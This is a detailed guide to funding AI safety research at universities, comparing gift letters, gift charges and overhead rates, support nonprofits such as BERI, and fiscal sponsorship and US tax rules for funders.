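A conditions-of-gift letter records that both sides intend a gift. Stanford uses one when it is still unsure what the funder wants after consulting them. The letter also helps when a professor has already sent a detailed proposal and budget, which a university could otherwise take for a binding plan.

In Stanford University's *Other Support Conditions of Gift Letter* (2025), the donor agrees that any proposal is "descriptive, rather than prescriptive" and that staffing, budget and methods may change. Financial reports need not match spending to the proposed budget line by line. Stanford keeps all intellectual property and data and has the final say over how it uses the money. If the letter and the proposal conflict, the letter prevails. The donor also accepts the gift charge, so overhead is settled before the money arrives.

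The letter also has a clause covering any money left if the programme closes. A Stanford office-holder, such as a centre director or department chair, directs the remaining money to similar work. The template requires a position rather than a person's name, so the clause still works if the office-holder leaves.

Stanford has a simpler letter, signed only by the donor, for gifts under $100,000 from domestic donors and under $50,000 from foreign ones (Stanford University, *Conditions of Gift Letter Templates*). Under the September text of this letter (Stanford University, 2025), if the original purpose becomes impossible, leftover money goes to Stanford's general purposes, with consideration for the donor's special interest. A foundation that cares about alignment should probably prefer the longer letter, which keeps the money closer to the subject.

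Stanford's vice president for development signs the longer letters. None of the templates covers a multi-year pledge, so a foundation that promises $300,000 a year for three years needs a separately drafted agreement. The professor should involve the fundraising staff before sending any letter, because the staff may need to check the donor and will have to handle any changes to the wording.

A funder can use a conditions-of-gift letter to change the terms of an award, but not to hide terms it still means to enforce. The University of California requires its staff to consider every document about the same work, including the funder's call for proposals. If the call includes quarterly milestones but the letter doesn't, the funder should confirm in writing that the milestones don't apply.

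### What the funder gives up and the professor gains

A funder that makes a gift gives up the legal right to make payments depend on milestones, require the group to follow a research plan, veto staff changes or take back unspent money. Harvard University's quick-reference table, *Gift vs. Sponsored Research Policy*, describes accountability for gifts as "more moral than legal". A Harvard donor can hope to recover money only by proving that the university deliberately spent it outside the terms of the gift.

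The purpose clause is the donor's main protection. Stanford agrees to use a restricted gift as the donor specifies. To change the purpose, it needs the donor's consent, or a court's permission if it can't find the donor. Within the university, only the provost can approve a change.

The wording of the purpose therefore deserves more thought than it usually gets. "Research on AI safety" lets the group change topics as the field changes, including to topics that don't interest the donor. "Research on linear probes", which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, could leave the group with money it can't usefully spend if the method doesn't work. A donor who wants a middle option can name a problem, such as deception by language models, and leave the method open.

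A donor can also keep some influence by giving one year's money at a time. Each payment is irrevocable, but the donor doesn't have to make another. Donor-advised funds, which often pay Coefficient Giving's grants, work somewhat like this. Legal restrictions on these funds and on private foundations can make a binding pledge awkward, so the University of California accepts a non-binding pledge and treats each payment as a gift when it arrives. However, a postdoc may not accept a two-year job if the professor has only one year of money.

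For the professor, the main advantage of a gift is the freedom to change direction. Alignment researchers often plan experiments on current models, then find that a new release has made the question uninteresting or easy. A group with a gift can start a different experiment immediately, while a professor with a sponsored award may first have to ask the funder to approve changes to the plan, budget or staff.

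Gift money also usually has no spending deadline, so if a postdoc arrives six months late, the professor can normally just pay the salary later. Under a sponsored award, the professor may need an extension to avoid returning the unspent salary. Gifts require less reporting too, usually just a short account of progress and a summary of spending, with no need to explain why travel came in under budget and computing over.

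Harvard doesn't transfer unspent gift money to a departing faculty member's new institution. A sponsor with the right to recover unspent money can award it again at the new university, but a donor has no such right. A funder that wants to support a particular professor rather than a department may therefore want to give smaller gifts more often.

A binding plan can also help when other groups are waiting for a shared set of tests, or when a funder is paying several labs to run comparable experiments, because it commits the lab to a delivery date. A gift suits research whose value depends on the professor's judgement, such as theory or early exploratory work.

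### Gift charges

A gift charge recovers part of the cost of administration or fundraising, and the university normally takes it from the gift itself. Stanford calls it an infrastructure charge, Berkeley a research administrative fee and Harvard an assessment. Each university sets its own rate without negotiating with the government.

Stanford's charge is 8 percent, according to the latest figures on its rates page, which run to fiscal year 2025. The university raised it from 6 percent in September 2005 and hasn't changed it in the years listed since. Stanford's *Burdening*, updated in May 2026, says the charge still applies to restricted funds. Stanford adds the charge as the lab spends the money, so $100 of spending takes $108 from the gift.

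The charge applies to every type of spending, including equipment, according to Stanford University's *Infrastructure Charges*. An $80,000 server therefore costs a gift account $86,400, although the same purchase would incur no overhead on a federal award. If a donor buys the server and gives it to Stanford, Stanford waives the charge.

If a funder refuses to pay Stanford's 8 percent charge, the department can ask to pay it from another account that isn't a sponsored project. Both the provost and the chief financial officer have to agree. If they don't, Stanford must refuse the money. Sponsored awards with no overhead also incur the charge, and the department pays it if the sponsor has a written policy against indirect costs.

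UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006, revised 2021, due for review June 2025) sets a fee of 10.5 percent on research gifts and 5 percent on other gifts. Berkeley deducts the research fee once, when it passes the gift to the unit that will administer it. Of the 10.5 percentage points, that unit gets 7.5, central research offices get 2, and funds for future research get 1. Because most of the fee goes to the administering unit, a department has a practical reason to welcome the gift.

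Berkeley deducts 10.5 percent of the whole gift, which equals 11.7 percent of what remains for research and exceeds Coefficient Giving's 10 percent overhead cap. A funder that also applies such a cap to gift charges would have to make an exception for Berkeley. UCLA follows the same University of California classification policy but deducts only 6.5 percent of most gifts when it receives them.

Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and its engineering school (SEAS) charge more. Since November 2025, under a pilot policy, they have required at least 15 percent on current-use gifts, which can be spent in full. The charge applies to spending from the gift, except direct student support. Harvard SEAS's *Assessments* lists graduate research assistants' pay and tuition among the exclusions, and SEAS takes the charge at the end of each month.

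The two Harvard schools also require at least 15 percent on sponsored awards from foundations, so calling the money a gift saves little, though the exemptions differ. On a gift, the schools charge nothing on $100,000 for a doctoral student and $12,000 on an $80,000 server. On an ordinary foundation award, they charge $15,000 on the student's funding and nothing on the server. If a donor won't pay the charge, the schools normally decline the gift. In the rare cases where they accept it, the professor or department has to find the money elsewhere or get a waiver.

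MIT had a more complicated scheme in 2017. Canizares and colleagues gave three rates for spending from gift accounts, depending on what the money bought:

- 59 percent, the same as the research overhead rate, on the pay of research, administrative and support staff;
- 10 percent on graduate research assistants, travel, materials, equipment and most other expenses;
- nothing on faculty pay, undergraduate wages, or stipends for graduate and postdoctoral fellows.

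Under this scheme, an alignment group that hired a research engineer for $100,000 would have used $159,000 of its gift. A doctoral research assistant at the same cost would have used $110,000, and a postdoctoral fellow on a stipend would have used $100,000. MIT's research overhead rate has since risen to 62 percent, and the rate on staff pay may have risen too. MIT's *Frequently Asked Questions* on gifts requires gift documents to address the university's ability to charge "prescribed administrative fees" but gives no percentages, so a donor should ask for the current schedule before choosing an amount.

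Some universities let the department decide whether to charge a fee on a gift. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Charging Fees to Gift Funds* lets a unit charge up to 10 percent on research gifts from companies and other organisations if it can show that the money will take significant work to administer. The unit should tell the donor about the fee in the gift agreement or the acceptance letter. A professor there can ask the department for a lower fee without involving the provost.

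The table applies these charges to a gift of $1 million. For comparison, a sponsored award of the same size under Coefficient Giving's cap leaves about $909,000.

| University | Gift charge | When the university takes it | Left for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | 6.5% of the gift | On receipt | $935,000 |
| Stanford | 8% of spending | As the lab spends | $926,000 |
| Illinois | Up to 10%, at the unit's choice | Not specified | At least $900,000 |
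| UC Berkeley, research gifts | 10.5% of the gift | On transfer to the unit | $895,000 |
| Harvard, arts and sciences or engineering | At least 15% of spending, except student support | As the lab spends | $870,000, or more with student support |

A Harvard group that spends $300,000 of the gift on doctoral students would have about $909,000 for research, the same as under the cap. A donor would have to give $648,000 at Stanford, or about $670,000 at Berkeley, to leave a lab with exactly $600,000.

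Charges have risen recently at some universities. Brandeis University reports that it increased its rates between the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. Its *Gift Overhead Assessment* also sets out an additional charge of 7.9 percent on endowment payouts for three years. If a donor won't pay the Brandeis charge, the department that accepts the gift has to cover it from other funds. At a university that charges as the lab spends, a later increase could apply to money already in the account, so a donor planning a gift over several years should ask about this. Stanford applied its 2005 increase to existing funds as well as new ones.

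Low-overhead money can bring costs beyond the gift charge. Stanford adds a health insurance supplement to the pay of research assistants on gift accounts, but not to the pay of those on sponsored awards. Tuition can also cost more. According to Stanford University's *Stanford will cover more tuition costs for research assistants* (2026), from the 2026–27 academic year the university will pay 75 percent of tuition for assistants on grants with full overhead, outside the medical school. It will pay 40 percent on grants at any other rate.

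Stanford estimates that raising its share of tuition from 55 to 75 percent saves a lab about $8,500 for a typical research assistant working three quarters of the year. At that rate, a drop from 75 to 40 percent costs the lab nearly $15,000 per student. A professor with three doctoral students on a capped grant would therefore pay about $45,000 a year more in tuition than one whose funder pays full overhead. That is still usually much less than the extra overhead the other funder pays, but the professor should budget for it. A professor with a gift should ask which tuition share applies.

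### Gifts and a grant for AI safety research

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has described several of its awards to universities as gifts. One was $100,000 to Stanford for research on machine learning security led by Professor Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. The field studies how learned models perform in the worst case. Open Philanthropy thought highly of Tramèr's work, expected such research to matter for AI safety, and described the gift as a "small nudge" to the field. A gift suited this purpose because the funder was supporting people and a subject rather than paying for a particular result.

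Later gifts were much larger. In December 2024 the funder recommended $885,000 over two years to the University of Texas at Austin for AI safety research and field-building led by Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox. Longterm Wiki, a website that reproduces the funder's grant descriptions, records this in *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research*. In April 2025 the funder recommended $743,500 to Stanford for work led by Christopher Potts on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally (Longterm Wiki, *Grant*, 2026).

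The funder called its award for Percy Liang's research on AI safety and alignment at Stanford a "grant". Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* gives the amount as $1.5 million over three years. The funder hoped to speed up technical progress and help younger researchers enter the field, and it had already supported Liang in 2017. Its description of the award lists no milestones or deliverables, so the purpose looks as suitable for a gift as Potts's does.

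The funder's labels don't prove how the universities recorded the money. Stanford could have recorded Liang's grant as a gift, or Potts's gift as a sponsored project, depending on terms missing from the public descriptions. "Gift" is somewhat better evidence than "grant", because foundations call almost everything a grant. The evidence is best for the Boneh and Tramèr award, because Stanford staff reviewed the funder's page before publication and would probably have noticed a wrong label.

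If Stanford classified Potts's award as a gift, the university's 8 percent charge would leave about $688,000 for interpretability research. A sponsored award with overhead at the funder's 10 percent cap would leave about $676,000. A sponsored award at Stanford's full overhead rate would leave about $483,000 if the rate applied to every cost.

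## Paying for a lab's needs through a support nonprofit

Gifts and sponsored awards both go into a university account, and the university normally takes part of the money for shared costs, or overhead. A funder can instead pay a support nonprofit, a charity that hires people and buys goods or services for a lab. The lab gets the engineer or server it needs, and the university charges no overhead because it never receives the money.

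The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) has worked this way since 2017. It is a separate charity from the University of California, Berkeley, and supports groups at other universities too. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded it to help people who work on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

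### From a request to a purchase

The funder makes a grant to BERI, often for work with a particular research group. When the group needs something, one of its members asks BERI, which decides whether to help. If BERI agrees, it hires the person or buys the item directly. BERI said in its 2017 funding proposal that its executive director vetted every task for likely impact and for whether somebody else could do it. A lab therefore can't use the money as freely as it could use its own gift account.

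Once BERI has hired someone, the lab can work with that person directly. One of BERI's first contractors was a web developer for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley group that studies how to align advanced AI with human values. A student who had been running CHAI's website said she could email him a request and he usually finished it the same day.

How much this route saves depends on what the university would have charged. Suppose a Berkeley lab wants an engineer whose pay and benefits cost $150,000. A foundation would pay $240,750 through a sponsored award at a negotiated overhead rate of 60.5 percent, $165,000 if overhead were capped at 10 percent, and about $167,600 through a research gift subject to Berkeley's 10.5 percent fee. Through a support nonprofit, it would pay $150,000 plus a share of the nonprofit's own accounting, payroll and insurance costs. If that share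 adds 10 percent, the total is $165,000, which is $75,750 less than at the full rate and the same as under the cap.

### The first large grant

In March 2017 Critch asked the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on existential risks, for $50,000 to help start BERI. The fund gave $14,838, all it had at the time, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017). Other donors supplied the rest.

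In July of that year, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890, the amount BERI had requested for a year and a half of work: $162,490 for its core operations and $241,400 for contractors to help CHAI. BERI had also offered to hire contractors for additional work, at CHAI or elsewhere, for another $245,810, which the grant did not cover.

The core budget was about $9,000 a month. BERI wanted a part-time deputy director, a part-time operations manager and a contract writer-editor. Its executive director was a volunteer with a full-time research job, and he wanted to spend at most one day a week managing BERI.

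BERI's first priority for CHAI was a machine learning engineer, who would prepare CHAI's software for public release, reproduce other groups' results in a form CHAI could use, and turn theoretical algorithms into working code. BERI also wanted to hire or keep an event coordinator, a typesetter for papers, a Python programmer, an illustrator and a generalist for odd jobs. It planned to try people out on small projects, typically for two months, and budgeted for several trials in each role. It told the funder that it would move money between roles as CHAI's needs changed.

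Core operations took 40 percent of the grant. Calculated the way universities calculate overhead, core costs were 67 percent of contractor costs, higher than Berkeley's negotiated rate. The comparison is harsh on BERI, because it was a few months old and expected its core staff to serve other groups too. If the grant had included the additional $245,810 for contractors, the same core budget would have been 33 percent of contractor costs.

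Even so, the grant was not a cheap way to buy contractors' time. Under a 10 percent overhead cap, $403,890 would have covered about $367,000 of direct costs at Berkeley. The university would have had to spend part of that on someone to find and supervise the contractors, which BERI's core staff did. It is harder to say whether the university could have hired such people quickly enough to be useful.

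### Why the funders chose this route

In *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Open Philanthropy gave its impression that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support services. The Long-Term Future Fund expected a charity outside any university to work faster and be able to help several organisations. The reasons that BERI and its funders gave in 2017 did not include overhead charges.

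BERI similarly argued that it was small enough to make decisions quickly, could try several contractors before committing to one, and had few restrictions on what it could pay for. It also promised "very little bureaucratic overhead", by which it meant paperwork rather than indirect costs.

BERI's early work for CHAI supports the argument about speed. CHAI arranged its first conference at short notice and partly outside business hours, when Berkeley's staff were unavailable, so BERI hired an event coordinator. A larger university budget alone wouldn't have solved that problem. BERI's web developer also filled in while CHAI tried to hire its own contractor through Berkeley. BERI collected these testimonials for a funding request and chose favourable ones, but they describe specific events and come from named people.

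BERI also argued that some useful jobs suit contractors better than academics. Young researchers get little credit for tidying up a software package because their careers depend on papers, whereas a programmer who wants a job in industry can show the package to employers. This is a good reason to hire an engineer, but a university could also hire one if its procedures and salary scales allowed it.

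A support nonprofit can save little overhead for a funder whose 10 percent overhead cap the university already accepts, so that funder should probably judge it on speed and flexibility. A donor who would otherwise pay 60 percent overhead has a much stronger financial reason to use one.

### What labs ask for

In *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, a call for applications that followed its 2022 annual report, BERI offered academics help that would be hard or impossible to get through normal university channels. The requests it handles, or has offered to handle, include:

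- engineers, programmers and other experts, whom BERI can take on as employees or contractors;
- software, computing time and equipment;
- travel, including rides on an Uber account that BERI pays for;
- food, venues and staff for events;
- stipends for interns and visitors;
- administrative help, from booking travel to editing a paper.

A large grant can go entirely to interns and computing. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years for BERI's work with CHAI, to give CHAI's interns research stipends, software and computing. It also recommended a much smaller grant, $30,000 over three years, for BERI to support the Algorithmic Alignment Group, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads at MIT.

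BERI also hires for small jobs. In a 2026 notice, it advertised for an assistant to a robotics safety laboratory at Princeton. BERI would employ the assistant, who would work for the laboratory ten hours a week to start, at $35 to $50 an hour, for an initial six months. At those hours, the pay would total roughly $9,000 to $13,000.

When BERI buys equipment, the lab should ask who will own it. At the end of 2024, BERI's accounts included equipment that had cost $708,508. If BERI owns a server, the university may want an agreement about where it will stand, who will insure it and who may connect it to the campus network. But BERI's ownership could help a professor who changes universities, because the old university would have no claim to the server.

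### What has to stay inside the university

A support nonprofit can't take over the core of an academic group's budget. A doctoral student's research assistantship is a university job that normally comes with help with tuition and health insurance, so pay and tuition have to go through the university. Moving tuition outside the university wouldn't save any overhead on a full-rate award anyway.

The same is true of professors' salaries and of postdocs who need a university appointment. BERI could employ a recent PhD graduate as a researcher, but that person would not automatically get a university title, access to the university's buildings and library, or permission to use its data. A foreign researcher may also depend on the university for a visa. These things may matter little to an engineer on a one-year contract, but a postdoc who wants an academic career may care about them more than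 the salary.

Universities also normally charge use of the campus computing cluster to a university account, so a lab that relies on the cluster needs some of its funding in one. Universities may have rules about outside staff and about professors who direct research money elsewhere, so the professor should speak to the department before the funder writes the grant.

### What users told BERI

In January 2022 BERI sent an anonymous survey to 58 people it had helped, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, asking how much difference it had made. It received 28 replies. BERI reported that, on average, respondents thought 35 percent of the projects it helped would not have happened without it, and another 54 percent would have happened more slowly or taken more of their own time or effort. That leaves about 11 percent for which BERI made little difference or did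 harm.

When asked whether BERI had made any of their projects slower or more difficult, only one of the 23 people who answered thought it had. That person estimated that it had affected 20 percent of their projects, so the average across all 23 was about 1 percent.

In written comments, several users praised BERI's quick replies, and one valued how little administrative time it required. Another said BERI helped with processes that were "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". Complaints were mild. One person found BERI's advice good about 90 percent of the time. Another lost BERI's help after leaving an organisation and had to move the project's operations elsewhere.

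The survey is decent evidence that the people who replied liked BERI, and weaker evidence about how much research it made possible. BERI chose whom to ask and favoured people it had helped recently or worked with closely, so someone who had tried BERI once and given up was less likely to receive the survey. Anonymity reduced the pressure to be polite, but the respondents were getting free help and probably wanted it to continue.

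More than half of the 58 people BERI asked did not reply. If BERI's help was decisive for none of their projects, the average across all 58 would fall from 35 to about 17 percent. Like BERI's own averages, this calculation gives each person equal weight, so a professor with one project counts as much as a centre with thirty, and the percentages may not describe the typical project.

Even honest users would struggle to say what would have happened without BERI. A professor who got an engineer through BERI can remember how slow the university was last time, but can only guess whether it would have managed this time. For a foundation choosing a route, the relevant question is what would have happened if it had given the same money to the lab, which the survey did not ask. A project that "would not have happened" without BERI might have gone ahead with a gift and a helpful department administrator.

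The praise for BERI's speed is more convincing than the 35 percent figure, because users can observe how quickly BERI answers an email. The praise also matches what the funders hoped for in 2017. A better test would compare how long BERI and several universities take to fill similar jobs or make similar purchases. In its 2017 proposal, BERI planned to record the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, and the hours its contractors worked. It planned to share these records with funders in confidence, so a foundation considering a large grant could ask for them.

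### Splitting a grant between the university and BERI

Because a support nonprofit can't pay for everything, a funder can support a group through two payments, one to the university and one to BERI. Open Philanthropy has done this for a Berkeley laboratory and a student programme in Chicago.

Open Philanthropy recommended a gift of $775,000 to UC Berkeley for Anca Dragan's InterACT Laboratory, which studies how AI agents can work with people. It recommended another $59,400 to BERI to support the same laboratory. It also supported the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, which runs a summer research fellowship. Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago* lists $380,800 for the university and BERI together, including $245,000 for the university, which leaves about $136,000 for BERI.

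| Group | To the university | To BERI | Total | BERI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterACT Laboratory, UC Berkeley | $775,000 | $59,400 | $834,400 | 7% |
| Existential Risk Laboratory, University of Chicago | $245,000 | About $136,000 | $380,800 | 36% |

The Chicago split is less certain than the Berkeley one because the funder updated the grant amount in August 2025 and the $245,000 looks rounded.

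The funder briefly describes a single purpose for each pair of grants and doesn't specify which costs each grant covers. At Berkeley, the gift was probably meant for the laboratory's main expenses, such as doctoral students and postdocs, and BERI's $59,400 for things BERI could buy or arrange more easily. That amount would cover a part-time engineer or assistant, or a good deal of travel and software, but not a full-time machine learning engineer at BERI's salaries.

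The Chicago fellowship supports undergraduate and graduate students doing independent projects on AI and other existential risks. A summer programme spends more of its money on events, travel and short-term help than a research laboratory does, which may explain why BERI's share was five times as large. The university could pay its own students and provide rooms, while BERI could handle outside speakers, visitors and suppliers. But BERI can also pay stipends, so part of its grant may have gone to the fellows.

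Convenience explains both splits better than overhead does, because neither saved much in university charges. If Berkeley recorded the $775,000 as a research gift and charged its usual 10.5 percent, it deducted $81,375, and sending it the extra $59,400 too would have added only $6,237. In Chicago, overhead at the funder's 10 percent cap would have taken about $12,300 of BERI's $136,000. BERI also has to cover its own administration, so the real savings were smaller.

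A funder planning such a split can start from the lab's budget. The university's grant covers students, postdocs and campus computing, while BERI's can cover contractors, event costs and purchases that are slow to make through the department. Leaving some of BERI's money without a fixed use is worthwhile, because the main benefit of the second grant is a quick response to unexpected needs. The professor then has two accounts to watch and probably two reports to write, which may not be worth the trouble for a very small second grant.

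One grant to BERI can also support groups at several universities. *Grantable's Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, compiled from tax filings, lists a single grant of $1,596,000 for purposes that included CHAI, a Stanford initiative on existential risks and an institute at Oxford. The funder made one payment, and BERI dealt with each group.

### The Oxford experience

The Oxford group was the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study large risks to humanity. Its director of research told BERI in 2017 that Oxford might benefit from BERI's help. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to the closing statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk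 Research Shuts Down*.

*The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* quotes a passage from the institute's final report in which a former member blamed a "gradual suffocation" by the faculty's bureaucracy. In that report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) acknowledges that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and the faculty might describe the same events differently. Either way, the case shows that although a support nonprofit can pay for an assistant or a conference while a university refuses to hire, it can't renew an academic's contract or keep an institute open.

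### BERI's size, terms and newer work

BERI's spending rose from $2.4 million in 2021 to $7.0 million in 2023, according to *Siviq's Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which republishes data from BERI's tax returns. In 2024 it spent $7.6 million. Cooper's 2026 notice reports more than $8.26 million in grants in 2025 and more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries. BERI had 14 university collaborations at the time of the survey, but the newer count may include projects outside universities.

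In 2024, a little over half of BERI's programme spending supported university groups. BERI spent $3.73 million on its main collaborations, with groups at Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Cambridge, UMass Amherst, Stanford and Princeton. It spent another $197,000 on trial collaborations, which are smaller and open to a wider range of academics. Of the combined total, about $909,000 was grants to other organisations or to individuals, and the remaining $3.0 million paid for staff, services and purchases.

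An academic who isn't working with BERI can start with a trial collaboration. BERI has chosen trial collaborators through open calls with a deadline, and has asked that their research fit its mission. Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 for the 2024 trials so that BERI could accept more applicants. A trial suits a professor who wants to see whether BERI is faster than the department, but it is a poor basis for promising someone a two-year job.

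In its 2024 tax return, BERI described its main collaborations as free of charge (Siviq). BERI does not bill the lab, but donors still have to pay for the engineer and BERI's staff. For example, BERI strongly expected to extend the Princeton assistant's job after six months, but only if fundraising succeeded.

BERI's management costs in 2024 were $413,157, or about 6 percent of its programme spending. The figure is 9 percent without grants to other organisations, which take relatively little work for their size. Neither percentage is directly comparable with university overhead, because BERI's accounts probably count much of the work of hiring and purchasing as programme spending, and BERI doesn't have laboratories or a library to maintain. Still, the figures suggest that a support nonprofit's administration can cost about as much as a 10 percent cap allows, and perhaps more once all staff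 time is included.

BERI earns fees from some of its work. Its income from programme services rose from $279,826 in 2023 to $673,250 in 2024, though its main university collaborations were free. The extra income may have come from fiscal sponsorship, in which BERI, as a charity, receives and administers money for projects that lack charitable status. A professor should therefore ask which arrangement BERI is offering, and whether it will take a percentage, before putting a figure in a proposal.

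Fiscal sponsorship is now part of BERI's regular business. In 2026 Cooper listed it among the duties of a new deputy director, along with grant management and compliance in several countries. BERI had earlier housed MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers outside the universities. In 2024 BERI spent $3.2 million on MATS, nearly as much as it spent on all its university collaborations. MATS's two co-directors were on BERI's payroll in 2023, and in 2024 BERI granted $1.5 million to MATS Research, a separate charity.

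BERI also passes money to universities. In 2024 it paid $250,000 to Stanford as a subgrant, and in 2023 it paid $26,000 to UC Berkeley. These payments enter university accounts, so the university can apply its usual charges. A funder that gives to BERI to avoid overhead should check that BERI will spend the money itself.

BERI's public reporting has lagged behind its growth. In July 2025, its *Transparency* page listed annual reports and audited accounts only up to 2023, and the blog post that Cooper announced in 2026 was BERI's first in nearly two years. Tax returns show totals, but not how much each lab received or how long its requests took. As a condition of its grant, a foundation can require a report on the lab's spending, its remaining balance and the requests BERI refused.

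The balance matters most when BERI employs somebody for the lab. At the end of 2024, BERI had net assets of $4.3 million, but donors had restricted $3.4 million of that to particular purposes. The remaining $891,000 would have covered about six weeks of BERI's total spending at that year's rate. BERI may therefore be unable to pay a lab's engineer for long after the lab's grant runs out. The professor should find out how many months of salary the grant covers before offering anybody the job.

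## Fiscal sponsorship and subgrants to universities

A support nonprofit such as BERI buys things for a lab that belongs to a university, but some academic projects don't belong to any organisation. Examples are a summer school that professors from three universities run together, or an institute that its founders haven't incorporated yet. Many funders can't easily pay such projects because they have no charitable status and often no bank account. They can ask a fiscal sponsor to receive and administer money for them. A charity can also pass part of a funder's grant to a university as a subgrant, and the university's overhead rules then apply again.

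### Model A and Model C

US fiscal sponsors label their arrangements with letters from a 1993 book by the lawyer Gregory Colvin. Models A and C are the most common. *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire, 2023) found that 72 percent of the 100 sponsors surveyed offered Model A and 68 percent Model C.

In Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship, the project becomes part of the sponsor. Its staff become the sponsor's employees, and the sponsor owns its assets, bears its legal liabilities and has the final say over its operations, as Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* explains. In Model C, the project remains separate from the sponsor, which accepts donations for it and passes the money on under a grant agreement, sometimes by reimbursing expenses instead of paying in advance. The project hires its own people and handles its own legal and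 financial affairs.

Under Model A, the sponsor owns any server bought for the project, and the project could lose it if the sponsor got into financial trouble. The sponsor may also own the results. Superbloom, a design nonprofit that sponsors other projects, owns the intellectual property from its Model A projects unless otherwise agreed in writing, according to its *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026). An alignment project should therefore settle who will own its code, datasets and trained models before it signs. Under Model C, the project normally owns what it buys and makes, subject to the grant agreement.

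Neither model overrides a professor's contract with the university. If the professor uses university time or equipment, the university may have a claim to the results whoever pays for the work.

### Which model suits which project

Doctoral students' pay and tuition still have to go through the university. Fiscal sponsorship suits a side project that can run separately from the lab, such as a public set of safety tests that two paid engineers maintain. Under Model A, the sponsor would employ the engineers. The professor may not want to be the formal project lead. Ashgro, which sponsors AI safety projects, hires the lead as an employee, according to its *FAQs*, and a professor would probably need the university's permission to take a second job. One of the engineers could lead instead, with the professor as an unpaid adviser.

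Model A also suits a student programme that has to hire staff, sign venue contracts or bring people from abroad. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that sponsors other projects, had helped with 32 successful US and British visa applications by the end of 2025. Its *Seeking Expressions of Interest* lists Condor Camp and the Existential Risk Alliance among the nonprofit's sponsored projects in 2023. A student society run by volunteers may need only Model C if it is a legal entity with its own bank account. If the society is part of the university, the sponsor would pay the university, which may deduct its usual charges.

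Founders of a new institute outside a university can start under Model A and leave once they have their own charity. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Epoch, which studies trends in AI, both did this with Rethink Priorities. Apollo's chief operating officer said the arrangement let it launch "far more quickly" than it could have alone. In the survey by Petkeviciute and colleagues, becoming an independent nonprofit was the most common reason for a project to leave its sponsor. Founders should agree with the sponsor at the start how they will leave and what they can take with them, because the sponsor legally owns everything until they leave.

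Model A can also slow a project down. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, by a member of Rethink Priorities' sponsorship team, warns that a lawsuit against one project could hurt every other project under the same sponsor. Sponsors are therefore cautious about spending, hiring, travel and events. A professor seeking a sponsor because their university is slow may want to ask how long the sponsor takes to approve a contract.

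### Why the sponsor must control the money

A US charity can pay an organisation that isn't a charity, but it has to keep control of how that organisation uses the money. In *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), the IRS, the US tax authority, ruled that such payments did not endanger one charity's tax exemption. The charity had paid only for specific projects that served its own charitable purposes, had kept control and discretion over the money, and had kept records of how it was used.

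Without this rule, a donor could deduct a payment to almost anyone by sending it through a charity that had promised to forward it. A charity that only forwards money is called a conduit. Another IRS ruling, which Tax Notes reproduces, similarly makes donors' deductions depend on whether the charity has full control of the donated funds and discretion over their use.

A conduit can lose its charitable status. In *Determination Letter 201539032* (2015), the IRS revoked the exemption of an organisation that had collected tuition payments for foreign schools and paid individuals what it called stipends. The organisation had no written applications, progress reports, financial reports or procedures for recovering misspent money. Poor paperwork was not its only fault, since the IRS also found that it served private interests, but a sponsor should have the documents and procedures that this organisation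 lacked.

Under Model C, the sponsor should review a project before accepting money for it. Social Impact Commons' *Model C Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement Template* records that the sponsor has done this and found that the project will advance the sponsor's mission and that the recipient can carry out the project. The mission requirement limits which sponsors a professor can use. Educopia, for example, sponsors library and publishing projects and would have trouble showing that research on deceptive language models advances its mission.

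A sponsor can show control more easily under Model A because it employs the staff and pays the bills, but it must still be able to overrule the project's leader. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* says founders keep "autonomy and decision-making authority" while the nonprofit provides financial oversight. That probably describes how the two sides usually work together, but it doesn't guarantee a professor that the sponsor will approve every expense.

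### Private foundations and donor-advised funds

A private foundation usually gets its money from one family or company. If it funds an organisation that isn't a public charity, *Reg. 53.4945-5 Grants to Organizations* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to exercise "expenditure responsibility". The foundation must make inquiries before the grant, get a signed agreement to return misused money, collect yearly reports and report the spending to the IRS. If it doesn't, the grant is subject to tax. Most foundations would rather pay a fiscal sponsor that is a public charity, because those grants are exempt from the requirement.

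A foundation can lose this advantage by earmarking. If it gives a sponsor money for a named second organisation, or has even an oral agreement that lets the foundation choose the recipient, the IRS can treat the grant as made directly to the second organisation. The foundation may know who is likely to benefit, as long as the sponsor chooses completely independently.

Earmarking matters less when the second organisation is a US university. Private universities are normally public charities, and the regulation treats state universities the same way, so a foundation could name Berkeley as the final recipient without taking on expenditure responsibility. It has to be more careful if the money goes to an unincorporated student group or a start-up company. For a foreign university such as Oxford, the foundation can rely on current written advice from a qualified tax adviser that the university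 is equivalent to a US public charity.

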